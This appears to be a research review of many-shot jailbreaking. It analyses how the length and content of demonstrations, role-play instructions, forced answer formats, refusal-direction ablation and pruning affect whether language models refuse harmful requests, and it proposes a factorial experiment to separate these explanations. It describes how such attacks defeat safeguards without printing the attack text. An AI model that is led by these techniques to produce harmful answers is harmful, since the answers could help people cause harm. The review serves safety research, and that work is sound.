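The instruction matters a great deal. The experiments with the harmful filling tested a neutral instruction to be a helpful chatbot, a role-play instruction that cast the model as an AI without restrictions, and a more explicit jailbreak. The experiments with all the other fillings used only the role-play instruction, because it showed the changes with length most clearly.

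### A rise, a fall and a second rise

The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-70B under the role-play instruction. Each exchange is about 250 tokens long.

| Exchanges | Harmful | Half harmful, half safe | Safe | Meaningless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 32% | 83% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 93% | 90% | 25% |
| 8 | 4% | 29% | 90% | 61% |
| 32 | 2% | 2% | 45% | 47% |
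| 128 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 85% | 68% | 33% | 76% |

The rate peaked early, fell almost to zero and jumped again when the prompt was nearly full. Safe exchanges produced a higher and longer first peak than harmful ones. With essays, the first peak came later, at around 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Llama-3.1-8B's rate changed much less and did not rise a second time. It never exceeded 10% with harmful exchanges, but reached 22% with safe ones and 40% with meaningless ones, both after eight exchanges.

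To separate the effect of length from that of the number of demonstrations, Kim and colleagues filled the longest prompts with 128 long harmful exchanges, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful replies to 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests respectively. With half as many exchanges of each size, and so half the length, the rates were 3%, 4% and 31%. At full length, the rates differed by only 8 percentage points despite a sixteenfold difference in the number of demonstrations, whereas the last doubling of length raised the rate by at least 49 points for every size of exchange. This is their best evidence that length has an effect of its own.

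The subject of the harmful exchanges made little consistent difference either. Exchanges on a single subject, such as cybersecurity, often worked about as well as a mixture, although Anil and colleagues had found that diversity helped. Kim and colleagues suggest the results may differ because their own examples came largely from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.

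They conclude that length matters more than content, and that models acquire "a general tendency to generate responses regardless of content type". This extends the general compliance account, because meaningless text contains no examples of compliance.

### Same length, different filling

If length were the main cause, fillings of equal length should have similar effects. At about 128,000 tokens, they did not:

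| Filling | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exchanges | 0% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half safe | 0% | 68% | 50% |
| Safe exchanges | 2% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful exchange repeated | 0% | 79% | 4% |
| One safe exchange repeated | 1% | 85% | 8% |
| Essays | 0% | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless exchanges | 4% | 76% | 10% |
| Meaningless continuous text | 5% | 95% | 18% |

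Llama-3.1-70B's rate ranges from 15% to 95% across prompts of nearly the same length. Kim and colleagues write that safe exchanges gave the Llama models higher rates than harmful ones at every length, but in their own figures for this model at full length, safe exchanges gave 33% and harmful ones gave 85%. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model they tested less fully, 512 different harmful exchanges gave 31%, and one safe exchange repeated 512 times gave 3%.

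Harmfulness doesn't explain the table either, since dummy text did better than harmful exchanges in Llama-3.1-70B and much worse in Qwen2.5-7B. These models may handle text badly near the longest prompt they can accept, in ways that depend on the text. GPT-4o might also have counted confused replies as harmful if they didn't refuse, so it is hard to know what the replies were like.

The early peak has even less to do with length. One safe exchange, only about 250 tokens long, took Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%.

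### What the role-play instruction may have done

With no exchanges between the role-play instruction and the harmful request, Llama-3.1-70B nearly always refused, even though the instruction pressed it to comply. That sequence looks very much like a jailbreak, and a few safe exchanges in between might make it look less like one. If so, the safe exchanges made the model less likely to refuse the instruction, without teaching it anything about how to treat harmful requests.

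The results with the neutral instruction support this explanation. When the filling was harmful exchanges, none of the six models exceeded 10% at any length short of the full prompt, so the early peak disappeared. The explanation would also account for the later fall, since the role-play instruction lies further from the request as the filling grows and may lose its influence. The role-play instruction also told the model to begin and end every reply with set phrases. If the demonstrated replies lacked these phrases, as replies from public datasets presumably would, each exchange also showed an assistant ignoring the instruction.

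The jump at full length is different because it also happened under the neutral instruction. Llama-3.1-70B reached 78% and Qwen2.5-7B 92%, although Qwen2.5-72B reached only 4% and the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero. But Kim and colleagues ran the neutral instruction only with harmful exchanges, so we cannot tell from these figures whether 128,000 tokens of harmless text would have had the same effect.

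### Fifty requests and five shuffles

With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Running the same requests five times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of requests. The largest gaps in the tables are well beyond this margin, but many of the smaller ones are not.

The five runs may have used the same examples when the prompt had only one or two exchanges. Shuffling should change which examples appear in such short prompts, yet the reported variation between runs is often zero. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, scored 36% after two harmful exchanges in every run.

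This matters because the choice of example can change the result a lot. In the repetition test, Kim and colleagues list five harmful and five safe questions, apparently one for each run. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 32% after a single harmful exchange, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so some examples must have worked far better than others. It averaged 66% after a single safe exchange, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The early advantage of safe exchanges therefore probably isn't due to one unusual example, at least in this model and under this instruction, but its size is uncertain.

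### The same model before chat training

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the pattern reversed. Harmful exchanges made harmful replies more common, and safe exchanges had little effect. They note that chat training seems to have improved the model's defence against harmful exchanges while making it more vulnerable to safe ones.

Meta's safety training is a likely reason for the first change. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned these models on examples of safe behaviour that followed demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, and this largely neutralised attacks with up to 256 demonstrations. A model trained this way may be more likely to refuse after a run of harmful exchanges, but not after safe exchanges or dummy text.

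The weak effect of harmful exchanges on the chat model may then reflect Meta's defence more than in-context learning. In the base model, which lacked the defence, the content of the exchanges mattered as the answering rule predicts. I would not give this result too much weight, though, because base models have no refusal training to overcome. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to most harmful requests without any demonstrations. It is unclear why the newer base model gave so few harmful replies after safe exchanges.

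### The conflict with Dai and Patel

Dai and Patel tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B too and found the opposite: harmful demonstrations raised compliance and harmless ones lowered it. They do not cite Kim and colleagues, so they do not discuss the disagreement. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Role-play that presses for compliance, in all comparisons of fillings | None described |
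| Longest prompt | About 128,000 tokens | 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters, or very roughly 64,000 tokens |
| Form of the demonstrations | Text with typed "User:" and "Assistant:" labels | Earlier turns of a real conversation |
| Source of the replies | Different public datasets for harmful and safe exchanges | One model wrote both kinds |
| Judge | GPT-4o, asked whether the reply is harmful | WildGuard, used to detect refusals |
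| Test requests | 50, chosen because models refused them | 1,404 from three benchmarks |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no demonstrations | 2% | 33.8% |

Prompt length is unlikely to explain the conflict. Both studies cover the range from 4 to 128 exchanges, and in Kim and colleagues' results for this model, the advantage of safe exchanges is clearest within that range, at eight. The choice of judge probably matters little too, because both judges mainly separate refusals from other replies.

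The form of the demonstrations could explain why harmful ones failed in one study and worked in the other. The same model almost stopped giving harmful answers when Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the real role tags with invented ones, and typed labels are much closer to invented tags than to real ones. Their comparison also controls for length, because changing the tags leaves the prompt about as long as before. If length alone had produced the harmful answers, the model should have kept giving them after the change.

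The choice of requests could explain why only Dai and Patel saw harmless demonstrations reduce compliance. A compliance rate of 2% can hardly fall. Dai and Patel's 1,404 requests also include many that Llama-3.1-8B already answered some of the time, and demonstrations may change responses to these borderline requests more easily than responses to requests that several models firmly refuse.

The rise after safe exchanges remains to be explained, and the role-play instruction is its most plausible cause. Running Kim and colleagues' safe exchanges with their neutral instruction, and changing nothing else, would test this directly. If Llama-3.1-8B and 70B kept refusing after a few safe exchanges, the early rise must have depended on the role-play instruction, and the two studies would no longer disagree about what harmless exchanges do by themselves. If the rate rose anyway, there would be much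 better support for a general tendency to respond, and the real conversation turns would become the most likely reason that Dai and Patel saw no such rise. On the 70B model, the same run would also show whether the jump at full length needs harmful content.

Dai and Patel's results make it hard to treat length as a general cause. In three of the four models they tested, compliance rose with the harmful share even when the number of demonstrations was fixed and their lengths were similar. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction using eight demonstrations throughout.

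### Refusal in other long prompts

Several studies have tested long prompts that do not consist of demonstrations. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, collected documents averaging about 5,400 words on sensitive subjects and wrote a risky instruction for each. All 16 models they tested gave safe replies less often with the document than with the instruction alone. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of safe replies fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

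Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues tried the instruction both before and after the document, and counted a case as safe only if both replies were safe. If the document had made no difference, a model that was safe 74.2% of the time in each position would still have been safe in both at least 48.4% of the time, so the scoring cannot account for the whole drop. The content of the documents might explain the rest, because they are about the same subject as the instruction, and some instructions may be hard to act on without them. Lu and colleagues report that related documents and longer inputs each made replies less safe.

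Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of text. The models were working as agents, using software tools over several steps. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, though the results section says it only halved. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high and steady.

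At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the drop in refusals did not make it more dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the added refusals. Long prompts can evidently make a model refuse either more or less often, which differs from giving it a general tendency to respond.

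Conversations that grow longer turn by turn are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused, and the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. Many of the user's later messages were harmless, but the models' replies did not become correspondingly safer. The models' earlier concessions were still in the prompt, and these resemble harmful demonstrations more than padding. The researchers caution that the result does not show that accumulated context is the only cause.

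The most direct evidence on length comes from a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed plainly stated harmful requests inside long stretches of other text and asked the model to combine the information. Averaged over 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of safe outcomes was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%.

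These figures may slightly overstate the models' safety, since a model that overlooked the buried request would count as safe. Even so, 64,000 tokens of other text had very little effect on most of them. Fu and colleagues stopped at half the length at which Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B suddenly failed, so their control does not rule out a failure near a model's context limit.

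## What happens inside the model

A reply that helps with a harmful request looks the same whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Measurements inside the model can distinguish these cases. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at every token each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for one pattern in the activations that appears when a request is harmful, and another that appears when the model is about to refuse.

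If demonstrations teach only a response format, they should weaken the model's refusal signal but leave its harm signal as strong as before. If they change how the model represents the request, so that it processes a forbidden question about paper boats as an ordinary craft question, they should weaken both signals.

A steady harm signal would not prove the format account, though, because the answering rule predicts the same signal. A model can hardly apply a rule about harmful requests without detecting that a request is harmful.

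### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple pattern that controls refusal. They averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean of h(x) over harmful requests − mean of h(x) over harmless requests

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x at a chosen layer and token. The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Scaling it to length 1 gives r̂. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation the part that lies along it:

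h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

With only two numbers per activation, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction r at every layer and token, then gave the models 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Both results are causal evidence that r affects refusal. But the formula for r compares harmful requests, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it answers, so r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture.

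There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they pointed different ways, although adding any of them changed behaviour similarly. Removing directions left other components of refusal intact, so a decrease along one direction may not reflect the model's whole tendency to refuse.

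### Harmfulness as a separate signal

In a chat prompt, a few fixed template tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, applied the same subtraction at two positions. It gave a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template, just before the reply.

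Steering showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models treated harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. In successful jailbreaks, measured at layer 27, prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal in place, and requests disguised as code lowered both.

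The model complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was active, so a reading along this direction indicates only a tendency to refuse. Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Both signals came back strongly for the persona prompts and reworded requests, so the model represented the harm while it was writing the answer. Jailbreaks can evidently work whether or not they hide the harm, so these results don't establish how demonstrations work.

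In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a prompt refusal begins. They took 40 pairs of questions that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" or "cake", and copied activations from the harmful question into the harmless one to see whether the model would refuse. Copying worked best at the harmful word and just after it, and less well at the end of the prompt. The signal near the harmful word often survived jailbreaks that add text after the request.

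That resistance may not carry over to demonstrations. A model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so text added after a request cannot change the request's activations. Demonstrations can change all of them because they come before the request.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured both positions in models whose refusals had weakened for another reason, fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five datasets, producing 138 versions. Three datasets were instruction-style, with varied requests and helpful answers, and two were task-style, with maths problems and medical exam questions.

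In the main set of seven models, the instruction-style data raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in 54 of 63 versions. The task-style data mostly changed compliance by a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points.

Cao and colleagues then asked whether the weakened models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads harmfulness from the activations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart it placed the two kinds of request:

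d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

The table gives the median d′ after fine-tuning as a fraction of its original value, so 1 means no loss.

| Where the probe read the activations | Versions with weaker refusal | Versions that kept refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

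Even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, the representations of harmful and harmless requests remained distinct at the request itself. At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones, and those of the requests the model went on to answer had moved furthest. The probe performed worse on requests from sources it had not seen in training. On those requests, the weakened models kept 0.84 of the separation at the request and 0.46 at the end of the template, so the contrast between the two positions was smaller but still clear.

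If demonstrations worked like training examples, the format and general compliance accounts would predict this pattern, in which helpful replies to harmless requests weaken refusal but the model still registers harm. Llama-3.1-8B does not fit the parallel. Instruction-style training raised its compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, but Dai and Patel found that adding harmless demonstrations to harmful ones lowered it. OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning fits better, because harmless demonstrations raised its compliance.

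The two experiments on Llama do not strictly contradict each other. Cao and colleagues trained the model on 1,600 examples from different sources, which changed its weights, while demonstrations leave the weights unchanged. The probe also shows only that information about harm is available, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the model uses it. Still, the difference is a good reason not to assume that showing a model an exchange has the same effect as training on it.

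### A format that leaves no room for a refusal

A format can lower the refusal signal itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, giving each to the model either in open form or with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it usually refused in open form.

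The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how closely the activations aligned with the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For questions that Llama usually refused, it was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03.

The instruction to give only a letter accounted for most of the drop in refusal. Without it, the usual first word of a refusal had a probability of around 0.5, even when the prompt included the options and a closing "Answer:". Adding the instruction cut this to 0.05. In the main multiple-choice prompt, switching off ten components that promote the answer letters raised the probability only slightly, from under 0.01 to about 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, the similarity scores gave only weak support, and switching off such components did not restore refusal.

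This shows that a format can interfere with refusal before the first word of the reply. But a single-letter reply leaves no room to decline, unlike a numbered list or a reply that begins "Answer:". The experiment also set the format with an instruction and included no demonstrations. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure harmfulness separately, so the questions may simply have seemed less harmful when they looked like an exam.

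### Activations as demonstrations accumulate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, come closest to measuring the effect shot by shot. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. They plotted these along the two directions in which a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts varied most.

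In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations started among those of harmful prompts, and each increase in the number of demonstrations moved them closer to those of harmless prompts. By 16 demonstrations, they were on the harmless side.

Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as the request crossing the model's boundary between harmful and harmless. Cao and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, because in their fine-tuned models, activations at the end of the template also drifted towards the harmless side while the harm signal at the request stayed intact. A single reading at the last token therefore cannot show whether a model no longer registers harm or has become less inclined to refuse. The plot also covers only harmful demonstrations, so the drift might partly reflect a longer prompt or a run of helpful replies.

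Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that reading demonstrations affects the model roughly as a training step on them would. In their approximation, the shift in activations equals a step size multiplied by the average effect of the N demonstrations. This average does not necessarily grow with N, so the formula explains a steady drift only if the step size grows with N.

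Chen and colleagues also built a defence on this idea, which adds one example of a refusal after the harmful request. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example lowered the rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% in the middle. Text after a request cannot change the activations within it, so the defence cannot work by moving the request's activations back to the safe side, as Chen and colleagues describe. The example must instead affect the processing of the text that comes after it, which fits Dai and Patel's finding that recent exchanges have a strong effect.

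Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether demonstrations reproduce the effect of removing the refusal direction. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, up to 64 harmful demonstrations and compared its activations with those it had when they removed the refusal direction. It took 32 to 64 demonstrations to overcome refusal, but the two sets of activations grew further apart as the number of demonstrations rose. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model, although Bigelow and colleagues had described both as adding to the same log odds.

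Overall distance is a poor test of whether demonstrations remove the refusal direction, because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. In the earlier two-number example, removing refusal turned (3, 4) into (0, 4), a distance of 3. If demonstrations turned (3, 4) into (0, 9), they would remove the refusal part just as completely, but the result would be 5 away from (0, 4). Mishra and colleagues' result shows that demonstrations change activations in other ways, but not whether they also remove the refusal direction.

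### Where copied answers take effect

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found where in the model false demonstrations take effect during ordinary classification tasks. They gave eleven models prompts with either correct labels or consistently swapped ones, then decoded a prediction from each layer as if it were the last.

In the early layers, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. The accuracies then diverged at the same layers on almost every dataset. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. When the researchers removed every layer after layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels fell by less than two points. Its accuracy with swapped labels rose from 37% to 48%, so with those labels the middle layers held better answers than the full model gave.

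Much of the accuracy loss from false demonstrations came from attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose the demonstrations label tomatoes and garlic as "sport", and the model then has to label a beet. Certain heads in late layers attend to the labels that followed the other vegetables and make "sport" more likely. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads had little effect.

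These heads give more weight to the answers that followed similar inputs. If such heads also matter in jailbreaks, a model might draw mostly on the demonstrated answers to similar requests. That would fit Anil and colleagues' finding that demonstrations about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive answers. But Halawi and colleagues studied short labels rather than refusals, and most of the accuracy gap remained after they removed the heads.

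### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, intervened on a model's weights. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and gave every weight W a score:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer. Setting a weight W to zero changes L by about −I(W), so a weight with a negative score I(W) helps produce harmful answers. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, and removing it would raise L by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues set the most negative-scoring weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about one weight in 100,000.

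The pruned models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain why they were harmful, but under most jailbreaks they produced far less harmful material. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to produce it, so the knowledge had survived pruning. In OLMo-3-7B, pruning could reduce harmful answers beyond its effect on refusal only from the preference optimisation stage onwards. This is the same stage at which harmless demonstrations stopped raising compliance in the larger OLMo.

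Orgad and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking on 400 harmful requests. The table gives the average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, before and after pruning.

| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen 14B, pruned | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen 32B, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
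| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

Harmfulness rose with the number of demonstrations in the unpruned Qwen models but stayed nearly flat in the pruned ones. This is some evidence against the harmful-information account, because the pruned models received the same harmful text, yet even 256 demonstrations did not make up for the missing weights. However, pruning also made models refuse more often, and this test did not block refusals, so they may partly explain the flat scores.

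The pruned Llama's score, by contrast, climbed steeply between 8 and 32 demonstrations, and at 16 it was slightly above the unpruned model's. Either the demonstrations gave Llama another way to produce harmful answers, or some of its replies scored well without really answering the request.

Orgad and colleagues warn that a damaged model may echo harmful text from the demonstrations without producing anything new or useful. A judge that looks for refusal phrases, or one that only checks for harmful content, would count such a reply as a success. Dai and Patel's compliance rate would probably include it too, since an echo is not a refusal.

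To reduce the problem, Orgad and colleagues scored replies with the StrongREJECT classifier, whose score depends partly on how specific the information is to the request. Text copied from an answer about another crime should therefore score low, but text copied from an answer on the same topic could still score well. The researchers also kept the best of three attempts at each request, which makes a high score for copied text more likely.

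### The missing measurement

Of these studies, only those by Chen, Mishra and Orgad and their colleagues used jailbreak demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues used demonstrations for classification. The rest examined other jailbreaks, fine-tuning, an instruction about format, or requests without demonstrations. Dai and Patel likewise note that research on the internal effects of demonstrations usually concerns general task learning or personas.

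None of this work tracks harmfulness and refusal separately as the number of demonstrations grows. Researchers could place the same harmful request after 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 demonstrations. Each time, they would measure the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the template, and record whether the model refused. They would need to repeat this with harmless demonstrations of the same format and length.

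Researchers would also need a harmless final request as a control. They usually train probes on short prompts, so a long run of demonstrations could shift the readings for harmful and harmless requests alike. A fall in the harm signal would mean little if readings for the harmless request shifted just as much.

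## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Measurements inside a model can show how demonstrations change its processing, but not which part of a demonstration causes the change. A factorial experiment could identify that part. It tests every combination of several factors to measure the effect of each one and whether that effect depends on the others. No published study appears to have run the full experiment with jailbreak demonstrations, though several have tested some of the combinations.

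### The demonstrations

The experimenters would vary three parts of each demonstration.

- The request is either harmful or a harmless rewrite with a similar structure and length. For the model that refuses questions about paper boats, the rewrite could ask about paper hats.
- The reply is an informative answer, an inert answer or a refusal. An inert answer grants the request and is as long as a real answer, but it contains only filler, so nobody could learn anything from it.
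- The response format is marked or unmarked. Marked replies all begin with the same neutral label and continue as a numbered list. Unmarked replies contain the same sentences in ordinary paragraphs, with varied openings. The openings have to vary because a fixed plain opening would also be a format to copy.

The experiment would combine two kinds of request, three kinds of reply (an informative answer, an inert answer or a refusal) and two formats to make twelve kinds of demonstration. Refusals have no separate inert version because they contain no harmful information to remove. Each prompt would contain demonstrations of one kind, followed by a harmful test request.

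Every exchange would have the same number of tokens, and every prompt would have the same number of exchanges. To measure the effect of length alone, the experiment would add two conditions, one with no demonstrations and one with unrelated prose as long as the demonstrations.

The demonstrations should appear as earlier turns of a real conversation, with the standard role tags, because the same text can have a very different effect elsewhere in a prompt. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as demonstrated answers or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it unrelated questions. Seriously bad replies were 30 to 32 percentage points more common after the demonstrations than after the documents, which had almost no effect.

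The experimenters would use a pilot study to find the number of ordinary harmful demonstrations at which the model complies with roughly half of the requests. If it refused nearly everything or nearly nothing, changing the demonstrations could hardly alter the compliance rate.

### What the comparisons isolate

When all the replies are inert answers, comparing harmful with harmless requests shows whether it matters that the assistant answered a harmful request. Dai and Patel's rewritten requests came close to this comparison, but their harmful demonstrations also contained harmful answers. In this experiment, neither set of demonstrations contains harmful information.

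If all the requests are harmful, comparing inert answers with refusals shows whether it matters that the assistant answered. The two kinds of reply can have the same filler and layout, and differ only in a short sentence that accepts or declines the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale. The statement alone is better for this comparison, because a rationale would add a discussion of harm that the inert answers lack.

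Comparing informative with inert answers isolates the information, and comparing marked with unmarked replies isolates the format.

No single choice isolates the answering rule, because the model can learn it only from a harmful request paired with an answer. Under this account, answers to harmful requests raise compliance and refusals of them lower it. Averaging over both kinds of reply might therefore show no difference between harmful and harmless requests, because the two effects cancel out. The right test is whether the gap in compliance between answers and refusals is larger when the demonstrated requests are harmful. The general compliance account predicts the same gap for both kinds of request.

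### Inert answers as a control

An inert answer keeps only the harmful request and the fact that the assistant granted it. Other ways of removing the useful information from a harmful answer leave more behind. Wrong instructions keep the harmful subject and vocabulary, and a model might not distinguish them from correct ones. Answers about a different crime still contain harmful information, some of which could carry over.

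Inert answers also let researchers run most of the experiment without writing harmful text. Of the twelve kinds of demonstration, only the two with informative answers to harmful requests, one in each format, require it. Researchers could leave those two out and still test the format, general compliance and answering-rule accounts.

Researchers could also replace the harmful information with harmless information that a model still refuses to give. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) repeatedly reworded ordinary maths problems to mention bombs, drugs or terrorism until the model under test refused to answer. The answer is still a harmless number that a computer can check. Researchers could even carry out the paper-boat example literally, by training a model to refuse a harmless subject. Both kinds of refusal might be easier to overcome than refusals to help with real crimes, so researchers would need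 to confirm the results on ordinary harmful requests.

The main risk with inert answers is that a model may not treat them as answers. After thirty exchanges of filler, it might behave as though the assistant were broken, and finding no effect would then be weak evidence about the answering rule. Before the experiment, people who do not know its purpose could label each demonstrated reply as granting or declining the request. The experimenters should also end some prompts with a harmless test request. If the model replies with filler, it has at least learned to produce filler.

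No published experiment seems to have used a prompt that pairs harmful requests with inert answers. Kim and colleagues' dummy exchanges had meaningless questions as well as meaningless answers, so they never showed an assistant granting a harmful request. The closest result comes from fine-tuning. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that training on harmful requests paired only with a word of agreement could lead some open models to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 tended to agree and stop. Agreement without information could plausibly have an effect in a prompt too, but training changes a model's weights and may work differently.

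### Three outcomes for each reply

For each reply, the experimenters would record separately whether it used the marked format, whether it refused the request, and whether it gave harmful information.

The second and third outcomes can differ widely. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the opening of a base model's replies to unsafe requests and used WildGuard to judge the results. Among the replies that did not refuse, WildGuard labelled 69% harmful when they began with "Okay", but only 1% when two line breaks came before the same word. Two conditions with equal compliance rates could therefore differ greatly in how harmful their replies are. The harmful label was also broad, since it included replies that only repeated the request or only began to comply. Measuring the third outcome needs a stricter judge, such as the StrongREJECT classifier that Orgad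 and colleagues used.

The experiment also needs a rule for scoring partial help. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to cybersecurity requests into refusals, full compliance and "bounded assistance", which is useful but withholds the operational details. It separately counts requests blocked by the company hosting the model. Such a block can come from a filter outside the model, in which case it isn't evidence of what the model learned from its prompt.

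### Checks

A model might copy harmful text from the demonstrations. It cannot do this when the demonstrated answers are inert, so any harmful information in its reply must come from the model itself or from the wording of the requests. When the answers are informative, the experimenters would compare each reply with them and flag long overlaps. People would need to inspect the overlaps, since automatic tools may be unreliable. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found tools such as Llama Guard too inaccurate for tracing where the harmful content in replies came from.

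Judge errors are most dangerous when they depend on the format of the reply, because in this experiment they could look like an effect of the marked format. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) added a refusal sentence to the beginning of harmful replies, and all seven safety judges changed some of their verdicts from harmful to harmless. Removing the label and list numbers before a judge sees the reply would reduce this risk. The experimenters can also use two judges, as in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), which counted a reply as compliant only if two models from companies other than the tested model's developer agreed that it was. People should then check a sample from every condition without knowing which condition each reply came from.

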